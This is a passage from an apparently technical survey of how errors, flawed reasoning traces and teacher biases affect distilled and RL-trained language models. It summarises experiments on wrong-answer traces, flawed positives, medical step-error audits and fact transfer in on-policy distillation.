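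Corrected and harmless errors matter much more. Let c be the share of errors that a later step corrects, and h the share of the remaining errors that don't affect the answer. The rate of damaging errors per step is then ε(1 − c)(1 − h). At ε = 2%, correcting half of the errors raises the share of undamaged 50-step chains from 36% to about 60%. If half of the remaining errors are harmless, the share reaches 78%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* adds that most of the risk lies in a few tokens on which the rest of the text depends. If a chain has ten risky steps at 2% each and the others are nearly safe, about 82% of chains are undamaged, whether they have 50 steps or 500.

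Models often fail to recover, though. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted a wrong first step in Qwen3-4B's answers and let the model continue. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 41% of 100 competition problems from a clean start but only 19% after the planted error. Without this training, it solved 20% after the planted error, so the training did not improve recovery. With training that included planted errors, it solved 24%, but a difference of five problems in 100 could easily be chance.

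The errors discussed so far occur within a single chain. Distillation also raises the question of whether a student trained on chains with a 2% error rate will make errors at the same rate.

### Training on traces that all end in wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case, a training set in which every trace ends in a wrong answer. The main teacher was Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, and the students were smaller models. The teacher attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers built one training set from attempts with correct answers and another from attempts with wrong answers, usually using one attempt per problem. They also trained other students on human solutions where those existed.

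They used competition problems from MATH, grade-school problems from GSM8K, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, which has no human solutions. In Countdown the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to hit a target. From 50, 42, 63 and 86, for example, it can reach 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The table gives each student's best accuracy at any point in training, in percent:

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
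|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 18 | 34 |

Two of the three students, Gemma and Llama, scored higher on both MATH and GSM8K after training on wrong traces than after training on human solutions. The MATH result is weaker than it looks in the table, because Llama's average over training was lower with wrong traces (15%) than with human solutions (17%). Human solutions were also a weak baseline on MATH, where Gemma and Llama did no better after training on them than they had untrained with four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen already solved 53%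 of the MATH problems before training and gained nothing from the teacher. The GSM8K advantage for Gemma and Llama is larger and also appears in the averages, though each training set there held only 594 examples.

On Countdown, training on wrong traces gave about half the accuracy of training on correct ones. A Countdown solution needs an exact sequence of operations, and a trace that misses the target never contains one. Training on wrong traces still helped, since before training the same three models had solved 6%, 16% and 9% of the puzzles with four examples in the prompt.

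Later work found even smaller losses. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) divided 48,000 long traces into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematical tests, students trained only on the wrong set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct set, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained model. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also found that training on wrong-answer traces improved Qwen2.5 students with 7 and 32 billion parameters over their base models.

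### Familiar style and partly valid steps

Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons why a student can learn from wrong traces. One is that model-written text is closer to what the student would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the teacher's correct traces and 0.58 on its wrong ones. To test whether this matters, the researchers had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. The paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score from 17% to 20%. With Gemma-2-9B, a larger student, they raised it from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for the teacher's own correct traces.

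Some of the gain from paraphrasing could come from learning the answer format, not just from the change in style. Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the human solutions, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with a "Final Answer" line in the form that the prompt requests, which the human solution lacks.

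Their other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer usually contains valid steps. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One of the teacher's traces correctly splits the choices into three cases: both mathematics courses, only algebra, and only geometry. It then counts 6 pairs instead of 3 in each of the last two cases and arrives at 15. Another trace counts the case with both mathematics courses three times and arrives at the correct answer, 9. The final-answer filter would keep this trace and discard the first, which has the better method.

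The researchers read ten traces of each kind from two teachers. Among those with wrong answers, 6 of 10 from the Gemma teacher and 7 of 10 from a Qwen teacher had only minor problems. Among those with correct answers, 4 and 2 were flawed. These samples are tiny, so the researchers also tested the idea by training. They asked the Gemma teacher for deliberately and completely flawed solutions, and mixed these with its correct traces in different proportions:

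| Share of completely flawed traces | Gemma-2-2B's best MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained student scored 12%, so training only on such traces made it worse. Its starting loss on them was 0.59, almost the same as on the correct traces. The two sets were therefore about equally familiar to the student but produced very different results, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. However, the experiment exaggerates the effect of a normal teacher's errors. In one of the flawed solutions, the model calculates a lemonade recipe by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. Training on the teacher's ordinary wrong traces gave a score of 19%, about the same as training on the mixture with 25% nonsense.

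### How much the structure of a trace matters

Long traces contain individual steps, but they also show the order in which a model tries, checks and abandons ideas. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried to separate this structure from the content of the steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematical traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which raised the fine-tuned model's average score on four mathematical tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the experiment with training traces damaged in various ways.

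Most damage to the content had little effect. Training on an equal number of traces with wrong answers gave 63.1%. When Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random ones, the score was 62.0%, although many of the calculations no longer made sense. When they randomised all the digits, it fell to 2.7%. Removing every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" gave 63.0%. The OpenThoughts project lost far more accuracy when it removed such phrases, but its method cut away most of each trace.

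To damage the structure, they had another model divide the traces into steps, then shuffled some of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems:

| Damage to the steps | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | 100% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling 67% of the steps erased nearly all the benefit of training, and the other two changes, at the same rate, left the student worse than before training. The replacement steps all came from correct solutions, so a training set can consist mostly of valid steps and still do harm. The students copied the style of the traces without the logic. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

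An earlier result seems to contradict this, but it comes from a different setup. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) found that rationales improved small students even when their tokens were scrambled, and that a few key tokens could be enough. In that study, each rationale came after the answer, so its order could not affect the answer at test time. The rationale served as an extra training signal, perhaps by pointing to relevant words in the question. A model that writes thousands of tokens before its answer does depend on their order.

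### Whether correct traces go with correct answers

When students write a trace first, their answer may not depend on it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used reading questions with traces that a program could check completely. In one question, the student must find where a person worked while also employed at a certain university. The trace includes the type of question (here, one about overlapping periods) and a quotation of the fact that answers it. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers substituted the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct final answer. They built the traces using rules, without a teacher model.

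The table compares accuracy on three sets of questions: CoTemp, about overlapping events; MARCO, from real web searches; and bAbI, made up of short artificial stories.

| Questions | Student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
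| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. The students often gave right answers after wrong traces. On bAbI, the small Llama model trained on correct traces answered about 94% of the questions correctly, but on about 72% of all questions it gave the right answer after a trace with an error. For the two small students trained on incorrect traces, there was no statistically significant link between whether the trace was correct and whether the answer was correct.

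These results may not carry over to mathematical reasoning, because the students hardly needed traces for these questions. In five of the seven comparisons, students trained without any traces outperformed those trained on correct ones. A student can write a nonsensical trace and still answer correctly if it can find the answer directly in the passage, but not if it has to work out an intermediate result first.

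### Isolated slips and errors that carry through

Suppose a trace should calculate 12 × 3 = 36 and then 36 + 4 = 40. If it contains 12 × 3 = 35 but continues with 36 + 4 = 40, the error is isolated, and the next line contradicts it. If it continues with 35 + 4 = 39, the error carries through, and every later number is wrong even though the addition is valid.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared isolated slips with errors that carry through the rest of a calculation. They trained Pythia-410m, a small model, on traces that a program generated for arithmetic and for finding medians. They created the slips by altering digits in finished traces, and the errors that carry through by altering numbers while the program was still calculating. The student still learned addition perfectly with isolated slips in 70% of the digits of every training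 example, and failed only at around 90%. Errors that carried through did more damage at lower rates, and above 50% the student failed at every task.

The researchers suggest that a student can ignore an isolated error because other steps in the trace still contain the right information. Simple averaging probably helps too. When Li and colleagues replaced 70% of digits with random ones, about 37% of all digits remained right, because a random replacement is correct one time in ten. Each particular wrong digit appeared only about 7% of the time, so the right digit was still by far the most likely. When all digits are randomised, each has the same 10% chance, and the traces carry no information about arithmetic. Errors that always go in the same direction do not average out, however rare they are.

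A natural trace with a wrong answer must contain at least one error that carries through to the end. It can still be good training data if the error comes late, or affects only one of several lines of work. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* that errors in the first equation of a solution lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy more than errors in the last.

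### Reinforcement learning after corrupted fine-tuning

Misra and colleagues ran that study mainly to see what remains of such damage after reinforcement learning. They used one student, the roughly 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B. They first collected wrong solutions from a trial run of the model and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as a wrong operator, an invented number or a forgotten step. A program then inserted mistakes of these types into the human-written solutions of GSM8K and recalculated the later steps. In one solution, replacing a division with a multiplication changed the size of a class from 18 students to 72.

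The program placed the error in either the first or the last equation. It also varied whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples in steps of ten points. Together with one clean set, this gave 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 datasets. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each, then ran reinforcement learning on the clean GSM8K questions with a reward for correct final answers. The scores count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right:

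| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.0% |
| Clean solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| 100% corrupted solutions, on average | 13.8% | about 60% |

After fine-tuning on the worst dataset, the model got almost no answers right and scored 43.57 points below the model fine-tuned on the clean version. After reinforcement learning, the largest shortfall for any dataset was 1.83 points. Across all 361 datasets, accuracy after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. Testing the fine-tuned models would therefore have done little to help a developer choose the dataset that led to the best final model.

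With fine-tuning alone, correct traces with wrong final answers did the most damage, and wrong traces with correct answers (flawed positives) did the least. The test scores only the final answer, so a student that reasons well and then writes an unrelated number gets no credit.

The researchers also replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line examples, each with a sum, one line of working and an answer. In the corrupted version the numbers were random, so an example might state that 655 + 115 is 26. A model fine-tuned on eight of these wrong examples reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for clean GSM8K solutions and 60.9% for eight correct short examples. The gap between the wrong and correct short examples probably reflects variation between training runs, since it is hard to see why false sums would teach more than true ones. But almost all the sets of short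 examples, which ranged in size from 8 to 256, outperformed every full GSM8K set.

The way the reward works helps explain the recovery. For each question, the model writes eight attempts, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to its advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of the eight attempts are right, each has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong attempt has about −0.6. The fine-tuning traces do not appear in this formula, so their errors have no lasting support. If all eight attempts fail, however, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 22% of the time has an 86% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 8%.

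A warm-up can therefore help just by making the first successes more frequent. In this study, the scoring program accepted answers only in an exact format, and the model without fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces. The short examples taught the format, whether or not their sums were right. The model without fine-tuning mostly lacked reliability, since with 32 attempts per problem instead of two it solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the others. Misra and colleagues suggest that training on full solutions also narrows the range of approaches the model later explores, which would explain why the short examples did better.

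A warm-up can also stabilise later training. In *InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason over repeated rounds, reinforcement learning without a warm-up raised accuracy at first and then collapsed. Larger models may need a warm-up less, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems without one.

Misra and colleagues tested only one small model on grade-school problems, using edited human solutions instead of a teacher's long traces. Recovery also depended on a reward that compares each answer with a known correct one. In fields without such answers, this kind of reinforcement learning can't correct bad warm-up data. The researchers also did not check the models' reasoning. The corrupted models learned to reach right answers again, but they could have kept some flawed methods that happened to work.

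### Flaws that the reward cannot detect

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a model judge, Qwen3-32B, to look for reasoning errors in correct-answer outputs from three models. The judge marked 20% to 40% as flawed. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. If accuracy doubles while that share stays constant, training rewards twice as many flawed solutions.

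As a model improves, its share of flawed positives should fall, unless its unsound attempts also reach the right answer more often. The ordinary reward encourages this because a lucky guess receives the same score as a full derivation. Reinforcement learning can remove mistakes that lead to wrong answers, as it did for the corrupted students, but it also strengthens mistakes when the final answer is still correct.

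Flawed positives can still be useful early in training, when the model rarely produces a fully sound solution and partly sound ones provide most of the positive examples. Later, when better solutions are available, rewarding flawed ones reinforces guesses and skipped steps. When Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same negative reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

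Their method, FAPO, changes the reward so that this shift happens automatically. A sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive earns 0. Training then makes flawed positives more likely while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and less likely once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Suppose 16 attempts include 3 sound solutions, 4 flawed positives and 9 wrong answers. The average reward is (3 − 9)/16, or about −0.4, and a flawed positive is above this average, so training makes it more likely. Once the model produces 9 sound solutions, 4 flawed positives and 3 wrong answers, the average is about +0.4, and training makes flawed positives less likely.

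To find the flaws during training, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate errors, using labels from Qwen3-32B. This added less than 20% to training time. In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO lowered the flawed share and improved accuracy on two years of the AIME and on difficult science questions, without lengthening responses. Qwen3-32B also measured the flawed share, which could exaggerate the drop in that share, but the researchers checked some outputs by hand too.

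A more detailed reward for reasoning can introduce new faults. Ding and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled, because the model had learned to write only the steps it was very confident about.

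## Errors the student adds when it imitates expert reasoning

A student can make reasoning errors even if every flawed trace is removed from its training set. The sentence "A normal troponin level twelve hours after the pain began makes a heart attack unlikely" uses a common form, in which a test result counts against a diagnosis, to state a particular medical fact. A student learns the form quickly because it appears in thousands of traces, but the fact may appear once or not at all. On a new case, the student can write an equally fluent sentence that connects a test to the wrong disease.

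In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked each step of a student model's medical reasoning before and after distillation to look for errors that imitation had added.

### An audit of medical reasoning

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions to training questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on US medical licensing exams. It wrote them with its long "thinking" mode switched off. The researchers fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on the solutions that ended in the right answer. They then tested the student on 1,273 new questions, sampling 64 answers to each and taking a majority vote.

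For the audit, they used the first of the 64 traces for each question. A program cut each trace into at most 12 steps, starting a new step at every numbered line, or at every paragraph if the trace had no numbered list. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged the steps. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and one step, but not the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall story could not sway it. The prompt told it to ignore tone and hedging and to mark the step's factual content as correct, wrong or uncertain. The step error rate leaves out the uncertain steps, which made up about 9% of the total:

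$$E = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{correct}}}$$

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

After fine-tuning, the student's average trace shrank from 5.6 correct and 2.4 wrong steps to 3.2 of each. The teacher's step error rate on the test questions was 17.3%, so inheritance alone does not explain the student's errors.

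The student hedged about as often as before, even though many more of its claims were false, so the wording of the traces did not reflect the increase in errors. Hedges still marked the weaker claims, since in both versions of the student a step with a hedge such as "may" or "likely" was over 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong than one without.

Models trained without distillation can also give accurate medical answers with faulty reasoning. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. The 68% counts traces with at least one error, so it is not comparable with a step error rate. If each trace had seven steps and errors were independent, a step error rate of 15% would produce the same figure (1 − 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.68).

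### Testing other explanations

Even on the 784 questions that both versions of the student answered correctly in the audited trace, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after fine-tuning. A final-answer filter would pass all of these traces.

Showing the judge the correct answer could also have distorted the result. A doctor who considers a diagnosis and later rejects it has made no mistake, but a judge shown the answer might mark that step as wrong. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and repeated the audit on 500 questions, the error rate still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%. However, hiding the answer weakened the finding for steps that proposed possible diagnoses. Errors in those steps had roughly doubled with the answer visible, from 31.1% to 61.8%. With it hidden, they rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically clear.

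Style was another concern, because the original student often wrote numbered outlines and the fine-tuned one wrote smoother prose. The researchers had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite each student's steps in the other's style while keeping the content. After this rewrite, the error rate was 26.1% for the original student's steps and 47.7% for the fine-tuned student's.

The student might also have learned to choose an answer first and then invent support for it, as a model can when it writes answer-conditioned traces. To test this, the researchers measured the probability the student gave its eventual answer before it wrote any reasoning. This probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation, and the student settled on its answer slightly later in the trace. Simple after-the-fact justification therefore does not explain the extra errors.

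### Why the direction is firmer than the percentages

Three judge models and a clinical expert gave very different error rates, but they all ranked the traces in the same order:

| Judge | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 12.7% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinical expert | 2.4% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

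The expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and mostly flagged false medical claims. Jiang and colleagues weighted the results to match the full set of steps. The rates are imprecise because they rest on so few steps and a single expert. The two smaller judge models add limited support, because they declined to judge more than half of the steps. If all the steps a judge declined were correct, the increase would be only 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B and 0.25 points for Hunyuan-A13B, but still 18.1 points for Kimi-K2.6.

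A judge can get the level wrong and still get the direction right. Suppose it flags a share d of false steps and a share f of true ones. If the real step error rate is e, the judge reports

$$M = f + (d-f)\,e$$

A judge that catches 90% of false steps but also flags 15% of true ones would report 30.6% when the real rate is 21%, and 50.3% when it is 47%. Both reported rates are too high, but the reported rate still rises with the real one if the judge flags false steps more often than true ones and both flagging rates are the same for the two sets of traces. A judge biased against the fine-tuned student's prose would break the second condition, which is why the style swap matters. The evidence that distillation made the steps less reliable is therefore strong, but the claim that half of them are false depends on one judge.

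### Where the extra correct answers come from

The student mostly gained accuracy on questions where it already came close. Jiang and colleagues ranked the correct option by how often the original student chose it in 64 attempts, then counted the questions on which the majority vote changed. They measured the change in step errors on a sample of 500 questions:

| Original rank of the correct option | Questions | Became right | Became wrong | Change in step error rate, in points |
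|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | 0 | 40 | +6.0 |
| Second | 196 | 123 | 0 | +10.9 |
| Third | 56 | 21 | 0 | +19.5 |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 | 0 | +13.7 |
| Never chosen | 48 | 7 | 0 | +14.8 |

The net gain of 119 questions accounts for nearly all of the 9.7-point improvement. A small shift in the attempts can change a majority vote. If 30 of the 64 attempts choose a wrong option and 26 choose the right one, switching three from the wrong option to the right one gives the right option a lead of 29 to 27. On average, the share of attempts that chose the correct option rose by only 4.7 points, about half the improvement in the majority vote.

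Choosing among a few options requires much less knowledge than writing a correct explanation. A student can learn to favour the right diagnosis without learning every symptom, mechanism and exclusion an expert would cite for it.

### Where the effect weakens or reverses

The same recipe had different effects on other students. These results come from 500 questions, with one trace per question:

| Student | Accuracy before and after | Step error rate before and after |
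|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students added fewer errors, perhaps because they had more of the medical knowledge behind the explanations. Mistral-7B was much weaker before distillation, and Jiang and colleagues think it gained basic skills from the traces. But its improvement is uncertain, because the judge could not classify 14.9% of its steps as right or wrong after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate after distillation would be about 57%, and the improvement would disappear.

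Training Qwen3-8B on traces from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised its step error rate to 41.1%, compared with 50.3% for the stronger teacher, but its majority-vote accuracy reached only 78.8%. The accuracy gain and the increase in step errors were both roughly half as large as with the stronger teacher. A stronger teacher may make more specific medical claims, which would give a student imitating it more chances to be wrong, though the audit did not test this.

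The student trained on MedQA traces also made more errors on other medical tests. On MedMCQA, its accuracy did not improve, and its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On MedBullets5, a set of harder clinical cases, its accuracy rose by 4 points and its error rate rose by about 13 points.

The results for mathematics were less clear. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, training on mathematical traces raised the student's step error rate from 6.7% to 11.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. The teacher's rate was 8.8%, higher than the student's before training, so the student may have inherited some of the errors. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the error rate barely changed, falling from 9.2% to 8.6%. Explanations there are short and closely tied to the answer, and the student already answered more than 92% of the questions correctly.

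### Learning a procedure without its facts

Medical questions require both knowledge and reasoning, so it is hard to tell which one failed to transfer. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with invented arithmetic. They made 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. Each table defines an operation on four-digit numbers, applied one digit position at a time. No rule connects the entries, so a model has to memorise them.

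The student learned 20 of the tables and how to work through a chain of operations from left to right. The researchers then trained copies of this student further to make teachers, so teacher and student were versions of the same model. One teacher learned the other five tables, and another learned branching calculations, where the model works out two parts separately and then combines them. Each teacher then trained a fresh copy of the original student through on-policy distillation.

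The skill transferred well. Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never practised, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra skill. The facts mostly did not transfer. Students of the other teacher correctly answered 13.1% of single questions about the five new tables, and only 0.5% of seven-step chains that used them. In the chains that Tang and Yang inspected, the student kept the correct format and passed each result to the next step, but most of the numbers it looked up were wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

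The cause seems to lie in how training compares the two models. Let P_S(v) and P_T(v) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a possible next token v. On-policy distillation often minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's own probabilities. The forward version weights them by the teacher's:

$$\text{reverse} = \sum_v P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)} \qquad \text{forward} = \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

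Suppose the teacher gives 99.1% to the right digit and 0.1% to each of the other nine, while the student gives the right digit only 0.1% and splits the rest evenly. The forward version then pushes the student towards the right digit about 85 times as hard as the reverse version. If the student instead gives each digit 10%, the forward push is only about 1.4 times as strong. The explanation therefore works best when the student gives the right answer almost no probability. Tang and Yang also observed students that spread their probability over several digits, so there may be other causes. In practice, switching to the forward version raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single questions about the new tables from 11% to 54%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 33% to 94%.

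This complicates the comparison with the medical audit. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text corresponds, on average, to the forward version, which transferred facts fairly well here. But the five new tables contain only 500 entries, and each appeared roughly 450 times in every pass through the training questions. A medical fact may appear in the training traces once or not at all. This lack of repetition could explain why the student in the medical audit learned the form of an explanation better than its facts.

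Tang and Yang also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on real questions, again using further-trained copies as teachers. One teacher learned the answers to 809 questions about facts from 2026 and scored 84.6% on them. Its student's score fell slightly, from 11.25% to 9.64%. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.41% to 23.88%. That gain is only 13 problems out of 201, but the contrast between the two students matches the results on the invented task.

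Forward divergence does not always solve the problem. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it further on ordinary text while also matching its probabilities to a teacher's. Both versions of the divergence improved the student's reasoning more than ordinary training did, but left it worse at factual recall.

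By that stage, the student knew 67% of the facts in the fifth that the teacher was most certain of, but only 5% in the fifth it was least certain of. For the facts in that last group, distillation pushed the student towards the right word only about half as strongly as training on the text alone would have. When He and colleagues used the teacher only where it was confident, reasoning scores were 71% higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall fell by 1 point.

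### Copying the habit of checking

Students also copy how often a teacher reconsiders. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, using traces from Kimi K3. Before this training, the student used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace, while the teacher used them in only 11%. Afterward, the student used them in 13%. A prompt to consider alternatives made such phrases 2.4 times as frequent but did not improve accuracy. The teacher was shown the correct product and told to be concise, either of which could explain why it rarely reconsidered.

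A student can also keep rechecking its work when it should stop. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. To make teachers hard to imitate, they trained them to keep solving problems while writing text to which a smaller model assigned low probability. The teachers remained accurate, but their students' accuracy fell sharply. On one set of mathematical problems, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 52.6% to 21.5%.

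After distillation, the students failed some questions that they had previously answered correctly by majority vote. On the knowledge questions among these, they often stated false facts with confidence. On the reasoning problems, they sometimes reached the right intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check with a phrase such as "Wait, let me verify," and switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same partial trace, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. The students had learned to check their work without learning when to trust the result. Some also repeated short phrases until the end of the response or drifted from the required format.

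Ordinary distillation may produce these failures much less often, because Zhan and colleagues had trained the teachers to cause problems. But an unmodified teacher can also guide a student poorly, even if its own work is accurate. Zhan and colleagues used the loss from on-policy distillation to compare right and wrong traces that a student had written for the same question. On mathematical questions, the loss favoured the wrong trace 22% to 39% of the time, depending on the models and the difficulty. On one difficult knowledge test, this reached 66%.

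### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to estimate which habits a student gets from its teacher. They let a distilled student answer new questions, then fed its text to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. For a sentence of n tokens, each model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities p_k that it gives to the tokens:

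$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

They sorted the sentences by comparing the three scores. The threshold β was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and the test:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three scores are within 0.1 of one another |
| Teacher | The teacher's score exceeds the original student's by more than β |
| Student | The original student's score exceeds the teacher's by more than β |
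| Boosted | The teacher and the original student are close, but distillation changed the score, usually upwards |

The researchers applied this to two DeepSeek students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 800 examples. The questions came from the 2024 AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. Correct responses also contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones.

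Boosted sentences had a less consistent relation to accuracy. They contained more rechecking and changes of direction than shared sentences or those typical of the original student. They were more common in wrong answers in the two smaller models, but more common in right answers in the later parts of LIMO-v2's responses. Distillation may have strengthened a behavior that smaller models use badly. But difficult problems lead to more rechecking and more wrong answers, so the correlation doesn't show that this behavior caused the errors.

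Liu and colleagues then used the method to choose training data. When a teacher had written several traces for the same question, they picked the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised the students' average accuracy on four mathematical tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing a trace at random, across four teacher-student pairs.

The labels reflect how typical a sentence is of each model, not whether it is true. Suppose a student writes a 20-token sentence in its teacher's style but names the wrong disease. The teacher might assign a probability of 90% to each of the other 19 tokens and 1% to the false one, for a score of 72%. If the original student's score is 50%, the method labels the sentence as the teacher's, although the teacher would almost never have named that disease.

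## How the teacher's biases reach the student

A bias is a systematic error in one direction. A teacher's salary estimates are biased if they are usually too low for women, but only noisy if they are too high for some candidates and too low for others with no pattern. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, as in the experiments with altered digits, but biases do not.

### Why more samples do not remove a bias

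Suppose that each of a teacher's estimates equals the true value plus a constant bias b and random noise with variance σ². The average of n independent estimates then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the bias is 5,000 dollars and the noise has a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, a single estimate is typically off by about 11,200 dollars. The average of 100 estimates is typically off by about 5,100 dollars, and averaging more estimates can't bring the typical error below 5,000 dollars.

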